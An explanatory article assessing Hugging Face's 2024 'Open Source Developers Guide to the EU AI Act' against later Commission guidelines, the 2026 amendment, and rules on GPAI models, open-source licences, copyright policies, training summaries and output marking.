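# Hugging Face's "Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act" (2024)

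## What the guide is and what law it explains

Hugging Face published its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* on 2 December 2024. The short blog post, written by staff members Bruna Trevelin, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Yacine Jernite, explains what the Act requires of people who release AI models, datasets and applications openly. Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest public platform for sharing such work. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026.

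The post is a primer. "Not legal advice" appears under its title, and a fuller disclaimer follows a paragraph later. In the announcement on Hugging Face, Trevelin promised only an introduction to the Act and some tools that might help with preparing for it. The post cites none of the Act's articles by number and does not mention fines.

The three authors reassure developers that, although the Act may apply to open-source work, in most cases its duties come down to clear documentation, some disclosure to users, and compliance with existing copyright and privacy rules. They add that "many of these practices are already common in the open source landscape" and point to what the Hub already offers: model cards and dataset cards (pages describing a model or dataset), watermarking in Gradio (Hugging Face's library for building web interfaces to models), and tools for redacting personal data and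 honouring opt-outs (rightsholders' statements that keep their work out of AI training).

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of a system. It needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to recital 97, a non-binding explanatory paragraph quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

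A developer who uploads the weights of a large language model to the Hub has released a model. If the same developer adds a chat window and hosts the application as a Space, the Hub's format for running applications, the application is a system. The duties for models and the duties for systems can then apply at once. Hugging Face and two partner organisations state this explicitly in a longer follow-up, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025, the "2025 guide").

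As the 2024 guide correctly explains, the AI Act sets separate duties for only one class of model, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many applications. Large language models are the usual example. A model that only transcribes speech is not a GPAI model, though an application built on it may still be a regulated system.

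The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A company that commissions a model can therefore be its provider without having written any code. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a freelance designer who uses an image generator for a client is a deployer. The deployer role applies only to systems, not to GPAI models.

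Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite mostly write "developer" where the Act uses "provider". This suits their readers, but the terms are not equivalent. Someone who trains a model and never supplies it to anyone is a developer but has not placed it on the market.

### Risk levels, and the separate track for GPAI models

The rules for AI systems depend on how risky their use is. The 2024 guide lists the four risk levels and describes each briefly, sometimes less precisely than the law does.

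The guide describes prohibited systems, the highest risk category, as those that "violate human rights". The Act bans specific practices rather than applying a general test of this kind. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The guide's one example, a system that scrapes facial images from the internet or CCTV footage, is too broad, because the ban covers only untargeted scraping to create or expand facial recognition databases.

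The next level is high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated under product law or a safety component of one, or because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. The Annex III uses can include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems have the most demanding duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

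The guide's third level is "limited risk", which the Commission now tends to call transparency risk. It typically covers chatbots and generators of synthetic images, audio, video or text. Article 50 requires letting people know that they are dealing with a machine or its output. Everything else is minimal risk and has no requirements under this scheme. When preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of systems would be in this last group.

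General-purpose AI (GPAI) models are regulated separately from these risk levels. All their providers have basic duties, some of which an open-source licence can remove, and providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act describes those models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A model's classification does not determine the risk level of an application built with it. The same open language model could run a spam filter, a customer-service chatbot and a tool for screening job applicants, which have three different risk levels.

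Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if their system's output is used in the EU. The 2024 guide describes the reach more broadly, as extending to systems and models that are offered to people in the EU or have an impact on them, but impact alone does not bring a system under the Act. The difference will rarely matter for a model on the Hub, because recital 97 counts direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, and people in the EU can download from the Hub. The guide's wording could mislead a firm in Brazil that uses a system only at home and whose decisions occasionally affect a European customer, since that firm is probably outside the Act.

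### What the authors chose to cover

The guide covers two of these categories, limited-risk systems and open-source GPAI models without systemic risk, because they "should encompass most of what is publicly available on the Hub". It gives no count, and the claim fits poorly with its earlier statement that the majority of systems are minimal risk. A more defensible claim would be that the two categories cover most of what is both on the Hub and subject to some duty.

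The guide defines prohibited and high-risk systems and suggests that readers who have one look up the further obligations. For systemic-risk models, it includes a paragraph on notifying the Commission. For GPAI models whose licences don't meet the Act's definition of open source, it includes only a sentence stating that other obligations apply. This gap is more serious, because many developers call a model open when its licence restricts use.

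The choice of scope also affects the reassuring message, which has support in the Act itself. Cailean Osborne's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, quotes recital 89, which encourages open-source developers to adopt model cards and data sheets. But the Act waives the technical documentation requirement for open-source GPAI models without systemic risk. Their developers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and an ordinary model card supplies neither. The 2024 guide lists both duties further down, but a developer with excellent model cards who read only the opening summary could think the work was done.

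### The timetable, as expected and as it turned out

In December 2024 none of the Act's main rules applied yet, and the guide described the Act as taking effect "over the next two years". That period was too short even then, because the last date in the law was 2 August 2027. The last date is now 2 August 2028. The table compares the guide's dates with the current ones, which come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from Articles 111 and 113 of the amended Act.

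| Matter | In the 2024 guide | What happened, or the law now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | No date | Bans from 2 February 2025; a further one from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI model providers | "Enforced starting August 2025" | Duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | No separate date | Began on 2 August 2026 |
| GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | No mention | Providers have until 2 August 2027 |
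| Code of Practice for GPAI models | By May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Transparency duties for systems | Enforced from August 2026 | Began on 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | No separate date | Providers had until 2 December 2026 |
| Code on marking and labelling AI-generated content | By May 2025 | June 2026 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | No date (2 August 2026 in the law at the time) | 2 December 2027 |
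| High-risk systems, regulated products | No date (2 August 2027 in the law at the time) | 2 August 2028 |

The second and third rows need explaining. The guide's sentence "Obligations for GPAI models will be enforced starting August 2025" merges two events that the Act keeps a year apart. Under Article 113, the chapter on GPAI models and most of the chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the fines for GPAI model providers, did not. The Commission's timeline has enforcement against those providers starting on 2 August 2026. For the twelve months in between, the duties were binding, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring them. A developer who released a new open model in October 2025 had to have the training summary and the copyright policy in place from the day of release.

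This mistake was fairly harmless, since a developer who believed it would have complied on time. The opposite misreading is worse, because someone who hears that enforcement began in August 2026 may conclude that nothing was due before then. The guide also doesn't mention that developers have two extra years to comply if their model was on the market before 2 August 2025, and this omission probably matters more in practice.

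The guide's wording happens to be right for transparency, since the duties and their enforcement began on the same day. The one exception was for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, which had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form. This extension covered only the marking duty in Article 50(2), so from August a chatbot's provider still had to tell users they were talking to a machine.

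### The 2026 amendment

The new high-risk dates and the four-month extension come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which the European Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation took effect six days before the original high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply.

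According to recital 40, the postponement was due to delays in the technical standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

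Because the 2024 guide set high-risk systems aside, the postponement changes little of its advice. The amendment's new prohibition affects that advice more. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under Recital 12 of the amendment, the ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The guide lists text-to-image generators as an example of limited-risk systems, but an openly released one with no safeguards could now be prohibited, since the Act's prohibitions also apply to open-source systems.

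Recital 12 makes some allowance for open releases. When people get round the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable for that system, taking into account its distribution strategy, such as open-source release, which the recital gives as an example. It is still unclear what this means for a developer who cannot recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

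### The guides that followed

The post has no revision note, and its text has not changed since December 2024. It describes the codes of practice as still being written and the level of detail in the training summary as under discussion. Newer guidance appeared in separate publications.

Osborne's guide for Linux Foundation Europe was published on 3 April 2025. Osborne says it builds on the Hugging Face post, and it focuses more on the law. It goes through the Act article by article, identifies the open-source exemptions, and gives the maximum fine for prohibited practices. It uses the old dates for the high-risk rules.

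The 2025 guide was published on 4 August, two days after the GPAI duties began. Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation collaborated on it, and its contributors were the three people who wrote the 2024 post, together with Osborne, Maximilian Gahntz and Brigitte Tousignant. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) presents the guide as a way to mark the arrival of the new rules. The guide comes with an interactive questionnaire, hosted on the Hub, that helps developers work out whether they count as the provider of a GPAI model and which articles then apply. It also corrects two of the faults in the earlier timetable by describing 2 August 2025 as the date when providers must start to comply and by giving the 2027 deadline for older models.

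However, the 2025 guide replaces only half of the 2024 post. It expressly excludes the duties for AI systems and refers readers who need wider guidance to the two earlier guides. For a developer with a chatbot or an image generator on Spaces, that link leads back to the December 2024 text.

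## Working out whether a release is covered and counts as open source

A developer with a model on the Hub needs to know whether it is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, whether they are its provider, whether a fine-tune counts as a new model, and whether the open-source exemptions apply. When Hugging Face published its guide in December 2024, it had only the Act to work from. The European Commission published its interpretation seven months later, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer should have a reason for departing from them.

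### Is it a GPAI model?

Under Article 3(63), a GPAI model must display "significant generality" as well as having the range of tasks and applications already described. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Hugging Face's 2024 guide paraphrases the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model closely, but it makes training on large amounts of data part of the definition, while the Act mentions it only as one case the definition includes. The guide gives no numerical threshold, although Recital 98 of the Act already contained a rough one. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale (learning from raw data without human labels), should count as general.

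The European Commission settled on training compute instead. Under its indicative test, a model is a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. It was still current a year later, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from July 2026.

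For dense transformer language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the Commission accepts this approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. During training, each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the model, which gives the 6.

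For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is twice the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, but even the low end of that range, 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is above the threshold.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model exceeds the compute threshold. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

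Developers who kept records of their hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so they can leave out compute spent on generating synthetic training data.

The Commission acknowledges that the test can be wrong in both directions. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech generates text and used ten times the compute threshold, but it is not a GPAI model if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or fill in missing parts of them. A model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally be a GPAI model if it is general enough. A developer whose model is near the threshold should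 therefore consider what it can do as well as its training compute.

### Is the developer its provider?

The Commission lists uploading a model for the first time to a public hub or repository, for direct download in the EU, as a way of placing it on the market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company hosting the repository, so Hugging Face is not the provider of other people's models on the Hub. When a consortium releases a model, its coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission wants each case assessed separately.

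The 2024 guide leaves out a condition that could take some developers outside the Act. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Act does not define commercial activity, and the Commission's hub example does not mention it. But the Commission wants its examples read in line with Article 3(10) and the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules.

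In the 2025 guide, Hugging Face and its partners interpret this condition in hobbyists' favour. They quote the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. This depends on factors such as how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not, in principle, count. They also cite recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, under which supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it. They concede that this recital probably does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, and call the boundaries "a somewhat open question".

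In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue for a much broader reading, in which "commercial" must include professional activity and so would cover a university. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, names public authorities among possible providers, and exempts personal, non-professional activity only for deployers.

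The argument is persuasive for public institutions but less so for hobbyists. Recital 109 says that people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes don't have to comply with the duties of GPAI model providers. The recital isn't binding, but unlike the Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act, it addresses these duties directly.

Few hobbyists who train a model from scratch will need this argument, because a single Nvidia H100 would take more than six years to reach 10^23 FLOP on the Commission's assumptions about chip speed. The dispute matters more for universities, non-profit laboratories and volunteer groups with donated computing time. A company that releases its weights for free to attract customers is probably engaged in commercial activity under either reading.

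### The research exemption

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to either paragraph. The 2024 guide doesn't mention either exclusion.

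According to the 2025 guide, the Act adds no obligations when the main aim of development is to publish the model and its data for science. The Act itself is stricter and requires research to be the sole purpose. Wernick and Meding point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service, which they take to mean using it in-house or supplying it directly to a research partner, but not placing it on the market. The Commission says that uploading a model to a public hub places it on the market. On their reading, a laboratory could therefore lose the research exemption by publishing its model alongside its paper, as the major machine-learning conferences encourage.

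Their reading fits the wording of Article 2(6) better, but recital 109 and a footnote in the guidelines support the opposite reading. In the footnote, the European Commission explains that it changed the compute threshold after its consultation partly because academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of its smaller reference models for research only. It considered these models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act". The footnote doesn't exempt anyone, but it suggests that the Commission is not looking for such releases. Wernick and Meding also call research organisations an unlikely enforcement priority.

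A university laboratory that publishes a large language model therefore has a reasonable argument for being exempt, but it can't be sure. Restricting the licence to research might strengthen the argument, but a research-only licence does not count as open source under the Act. If the argument still failed, the laboratory would have the full set of duties instead of the reduced one.

### Is it only a fine-tune?

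The "Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act" (2024) states without qualification that "modifications or fine-tuning of models also need to comply with obligations". This sentence is now seriously misleading. Read literally, it gives duties to everyone who adapts a language model to a new task, as many people on the Hub do.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's GPAI model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ*, a summary of the guidelines, that most fine-tuning, adaptations and minor modifications will fall below this threshold.

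If another developer fine-tunes the 3-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, the same formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9), or about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than 3,000 times what the fine-tune uses, so the fine-tune doesn't count. Since the model size is unchanged, the developer would need about a third of the original training tokens, or 3.7 trillion, to reach the threshold.

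Developers often don't know how much compute went into the original model. If they can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk. The example fine-tune uses far less compute than either threshold.

A developer whose modification exceeds the threshold has duties only for that modification. For example, the training summary and copyright policy need to cover only the data used to make it. Recital 109 already limited the duties in this way in 2024, so the guide could have mentioned this.

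The one-third rule applies to people who modify someone else's model. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. The rule is only indicative. The AI Office has since issued more answers, and CADE's news report on them, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions operational control over the resulting system as a factor alongside the level of modification.

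Most people who publish fine-tunes don't need to check any further for GPAI duties, and for those duties it doesn't matter whether their licence counts as open source. They may still have other duties if they build an application on the model.

### What the open-source exemptions remove

Osborne identifies four provisions that favour open-source releases. The 2024 guide lists the duties that still apply to open-source GPAI models, but not the ones the Act exempts them from.

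| Provision | What it covers | What it removes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems | The whole Act | Does not apply to prohibited or high-risk systems, or to those with transparency duties under Article 50 |
| Article 25(4) | Tools, services, processes and components used in high-risk systems | The duty to give the system's provider written documentation | Does not cover GPAI models |
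| Article 53(2) | GPAI models | Technical documentation for the authorities, and documentation for those who build systems on the model | Does not apply to models with systemic risk |
| Article 54(6) | GPAI models from providers outside the EU | The duty to appoint a representative in the EU | Does not apply to models with systemic risk |

The exemption in Article 2(12) has very little effect, although it looks the most generous. Osborne notes that it covers only minimal-risk systems, which he says carry no duties anyway. That is almost right, except that Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in 2026 but did not abolish it, and the exemption appears to lift it.

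The relevant exemptions for most open models on the Hub are Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Article 54(6) could spare a small developer outside the EU from having to find a representative there before releasing a model. To qualify for either exemption, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence, not monetise it, and publish certain information about it. The 2024 guide explains only the licence condition.

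### Testing the licence

The "Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act" (2024) quotes recital 102 to describe an open-source licence as one that lets users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model. It tells developers to choose a licence from the Hub's list and check that it fits this description. The check is essential because some licences on the list do not qualify.

In paragraphs 78 to 84 of its guidelines, the European Commission explains how to judge whether a licence counts as open source. The licence must grant all four rights. It may still require users to credit the provider and to share the model or its derivatives on the same or comparable terms.

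Apache 2.0 passes easily because it grants all four rights and its conditions mainly concern keeping notices and marking changes. The 2025 guide lists it as likely to qualify, along with MIT and OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

A licence that restricts use to non-commercial or research purposes does not count as open source under the AI Act, even if it freely allows copying and modification. The Commission lists both restrictions as examples of disqualifying terms.

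Llama's licence doesn't qualify as open source either, although Meta has long called the models open source. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3 need a separate licence from Meta, and the Commission also lists thresholds of this kind as disqualifying. This applies even though hardly any company is that large. The 2025 guide lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 among models without a free and open-source licence, so its provider has all the duties for GPAI models.

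Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, are harder to classify as open source or not. They let anyone use, modify and share a model, including commercially, but they ban a list of harmful uses and require users to pass on the same bans when they share it. Hugging Face has supported this approach, and BigScience, a research project it led, released the language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022.

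Under paragraph 80 of the guidelines, the licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. Every RAIL fails this standard. But paragraph 84 allows specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

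Paragraphs 80 and 84 conflict if both are taken literally. The Commission probably means paragraph 84 as an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. A RAIL would then need checking clause by clause. BLOOM's licence bans exploiting minors, which fits the exception well. Its ban on providing medical advice seems broader than the risk requires. It also bans publishing the model's text in any context without disclosing that it is machine-generated, a restriction that is hard to confine to high-risk uses. The Commission does not say whether one excessive clause disqualifies the whole licence.

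In the 2025 guide, Hugging Face and its partners acknowledge the exception but say that paragraph 83 rules out "acceptable use restrictions". That paragraph's examples are non-commercial limits, bans on distribution, user thresholds and separate commercial licences for particular uses. They do not include general acceptable-use terms, so the objection to a RAIL comes from paragraph 80. Until the Commission or a court resolves the matter, developers who want to rely on the exemptions would be safer with Apache 2.0 or MIT.

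### Monetisation and published information

A model with a fully open-source licence can still lose the exemptions if its provider makes money from access to it. Hugging Face's 2024 guide omits monetisation, although Recital 103, which addresses it, was already part of the Act when the guide came out.

In paragraphs 85 to 89, the Commission treats much more than charging a price as monetisation. It includes offering a model free to academics while charging businesses, making users buy support or maintenance to get access, and hosting a model only on the provider's own website, where visitors must pay or see paid advertisements. Optional extras are allowed, so a start-up can publish its weights on the Hub under Apache 2.0 and sell technical support, additional tools or a premium version, as long as the open model stays free and usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises do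 not count as monetisation, and under recital 103 neither does simply using an open repository.

The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Under paragraph 92, this information should include at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to integrate it into a system. A careful model card can supply much of this. Someone who uploads weights with an empty card may not qualify for the exemption, even under Apache 2.0, and would then have to produce the much longer documentation that exempt providers can skip. The training data itself does not have to be public.

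### Gated repositories

The Hub lets model owners "gate" a repository, so that users must log in and share their username and email address with the owner before they can download the files. Owners can also ask for further details and approve each request by hand. Owners who gate a repository could lose the exemptions.

Under paragraph 87, the Commission treats access that requires processing personal data the same way as monetisation. The only exception is processing that is strictly limited to the model's security and brings no commercial or financial gain. The 2025 guide puts this more bluntly, listing collecting user data as a condition of access among the things that are not allowed.

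A company that passes the addresses to its sales team would clearly fail. A research group that collects names and affiliations to show its funders who uses the model would probably fail too, since that has nothing to do with security. A gate that verifies users only to prevent misuse is more likely to pass, because paragraph 79 permits reasonable user verification that does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But it is unclear whether preventing misuse counts as "the security of the model", particularly once users have the weights on their own machines.

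Recital 103 is slightly more lenient than the Commission because it also allows the use of personal data to improve compatibility or interoperability, but that would not cover a mailing list. Owners who want the exemptions should remove an access gate if they have no safety reason for it. Those who have a safety reason should collect as little data as possible and use it only for that purpose.

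## What an open-source developer still has to do

Even with the open-source exemptions, the provider of a GPAI model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content under Article 53(1). Anyone who builds an application, such as a chatbot or an image generator, may have transparency duties under Article 50.

### The copyright policy

Training a model involves copying works, and copying a protected work requires permission unless an exception applies. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive lets rightsholders opt their works out.

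Hugging Face's 2024 guide explains the copyright rules correctly but summarises them too generously. It concludes that training on copyrighted material "is not illegal if you respect the authors' decision to ...". But a developer could honour every opt-out and still have copied articles from behind a paywall or books from a pirate site, and the model could still reproduce passages from them. Courts decide whether any of this infringes copyright. The AI Act separately requires developers to have a copyright policy. A developer without one breaches the Act even if no work was infringed, and having a good policy is no defence against a rightsholder's claim.

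The Act doesn't prescribe what the copyright policy should contain. One option is to follow the five measures in the copyright chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice for GPAI models, which Hugging Face and its partners summarise in the 2025 guide. The 2024 guide was written before the Code existed and explains only one of these measures.

| Measure | What the provider does | In the 2024 guide |
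|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Keeps a written copyright policy, makes someone responsible for it and follows it. Publishing a summary is optional | Mentions the policy but not its form |
| 1.2 | Respects paywalls when crawling the web, and avoids sites that the EU lists as infringing | No mention |
| 1.3 | Follows robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs when crawling | Explained |
| 1.4 | Takes proportionate technical steps against infringing output, and prohibits infringing uses in a usage policy or the model's documentation | No mention |
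| 1.5 | Gives rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain | No mention |

Measures 1.2 and 1.3 concern providers who crawl the web themselves. A developer who trains on a dataset someone else collected has no crawler to configure but still needs a policy, which could sensibly record how the dataset's makers handled opt-outs.

Measure 1.4 is harder to apply to open weights. A filter on a hosted chatbot isn't included in the files people download, so any lasting safeguard has to come from the choice of data or the training itself. The wording about infringing uses is easier to provide, because the Code allows a notice in the model card. Putting it there is also safer than adding restrictions to the licence, which could make the developer lose the open-source exemptions.

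The 2024 guide recommends finding opt-outs through robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should leave alone, and through an API from the company Spawning. It calls these "a good start", which is still fair. Under the Code, providers should follow robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs, so checking robots.txt alone is not enough.

The guide is less careful when it says that creators can "simply opt out" of AI training with two tools. One is "Am I in The Stack", an app through which programmers can have their code left out of a training dataset called The Stack. The other is a similar Spawning widget for image datasets on the Hub. A request to The Stack's makers applies only to The Stack and does not stop another developer from collecting the same code elsewhere. Under Measure 1.3, that developer is expected to look for opt-outs without waiting for a request.

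### The training-data summary

The 2024 guide could say only that the training data summary should be "relatively comprehensive". The AI Office has since published a template with three parts: general information about the model, the main datasets used, and relevant aspects of how the provider processed the data. The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment, in prose that the general public can follow. The provider should publish it on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model, which for most open releases includes the Hub.

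How much a developer must disclose about training data depends on where the data came from. According to Hugging Face and its partners, developers must fully disclose publicly available datasets, but need to give only limited detail about licensed data and a general description of private datasets. Suppose a group trains a language model on four public datasets, a newspaper archive under licence and a company's private collection of support chats. It would have to disclose the four public datasets in full but could be much briefer about the archive and the chats. This approach protects trade secrets and means that a developer who uses only public data discloses the most.

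The 2025 guide refers developers to the summary for SmolLM3, Hugging Face's own small language model, as a completed example. Good dataset cards can supply much of the second part of the template, but they don't replace the summary, because each card describes only one dataset and the summary has to account for all the data that went into the model.

Models trained on the same data can share a summary if it names all of them. If a later version uses additional data, its summary needs to describe only that data and link to the original summary. Providers who keep training a model after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content. The 2024 guide describes drafting and publishing the summary but doesn't mention updating it.

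### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, as the 2024 guide said and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm. Someone who offers an image generator as a working application has a duty under Article 50, but uploading only the weights does not create one.

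These guidelines are not binding either. According to a cover note, *European Commission's Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission (2026)*, the text would apply only after formal adoption in all languages.

The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The duties have applied since August, regardless of the guidelines' status.

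The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. The European Commission does not prescribe a technique, and a clear sentence above the text box should be enough for most chatbots on Spaces. The requirement does not apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person that they are dealing with AI. The 2024 guide warns developers not to assume that users know as much as they do, and the Commission also asks providers to take children, older people and people with disabilities into account whenever the general public might use the system.

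Many applications on the Hub don't interact with people in this sense. The Commission's examples include translation and transcription tools, recommender systems and code completion. AI agents do count, including coding agents. An agent that books a table or answers someone's email must disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people must build it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. The 2024 guide doesn't discuss agents.

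In one of the Commission's examples, a team studying whether people can distinguish a voice system from a human doesn't have to warn participants that the voice is artificial, even if the team has placed the system on the market. This weakens Wernick and Meding's argument that public release ends the research exemption, although the example concerns a system built for one experiment, not a model that anyone can download and reuse.

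The 2024 guide overstates deployers' duties by saying they must disclose any use of AI-generated content. Article 50(4) covers only deepfakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a bakery doesn't have to disclose that the cartoon on its menu was generated. Such text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

### Marking what the application generates

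Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The 2024 guide covers marking and suggests Gradio's built-in watermarking, but it omits detection. The European Commission considers a mark non-compliant if only the provider can check it.

Developers don't have to mark source code, translations, transcriptions, grammar corrections or very short outputs such as image captions. They do have to mark summaries, face swaps and imitations of a particular person's voice.

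Article 50(2) sets four standards that the marking and detection must meet together. They must be effective, so that people can distinguish the system's output from other content, and reliable, so that people can do this accurately under normal conditions. They must also be robust against common alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable with other providers' tools. These standards apply only as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. But the Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter that doesn't depend on the provider's resources, so a lone developer can't use a lack of staff or skill as an excuse.

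A Gradio watermark could satisfy Article 50(2) only if software can read it, the public has a way to check for it, and it survives ordinary handling such as compression. A visible logo or caption alone does not meet the first condition, since the Commission accepts visible labels only as an addition to machine-readable marks. The guide says only that the feature "can help", which is true, but switching it on is probably not enough to comply.

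### The labelling code and open-weight models

The EU's labelling code of June 2026 is stricter. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that signatories generally need at least two layers of marking, because no single technique meets all four standards. For images, audio and video, the two layers are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, believes that only C2PA, an open standard for signed records of a file's origin, currently meets the metadata requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and texts under 200 tokens don't need one.

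Signatories must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. Freshfields notes that if detection is expensive to run, providers of systems with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make unreasonably many requests. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance by joining a shared detector, so that people don't have to try every provider's tool.

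A single watermark on an image, from Gradio or any other tool, does not meet the EU's code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, so this alone does not make the watermark unlawful. But the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that non-signatories may have to compare their own measures with the code's and explain the differences. They can also expect more requests for information. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that there are no common benchmarks yet for testing marks and detectors, so it is hard to predict how strictly authorities will judge alternative measures.

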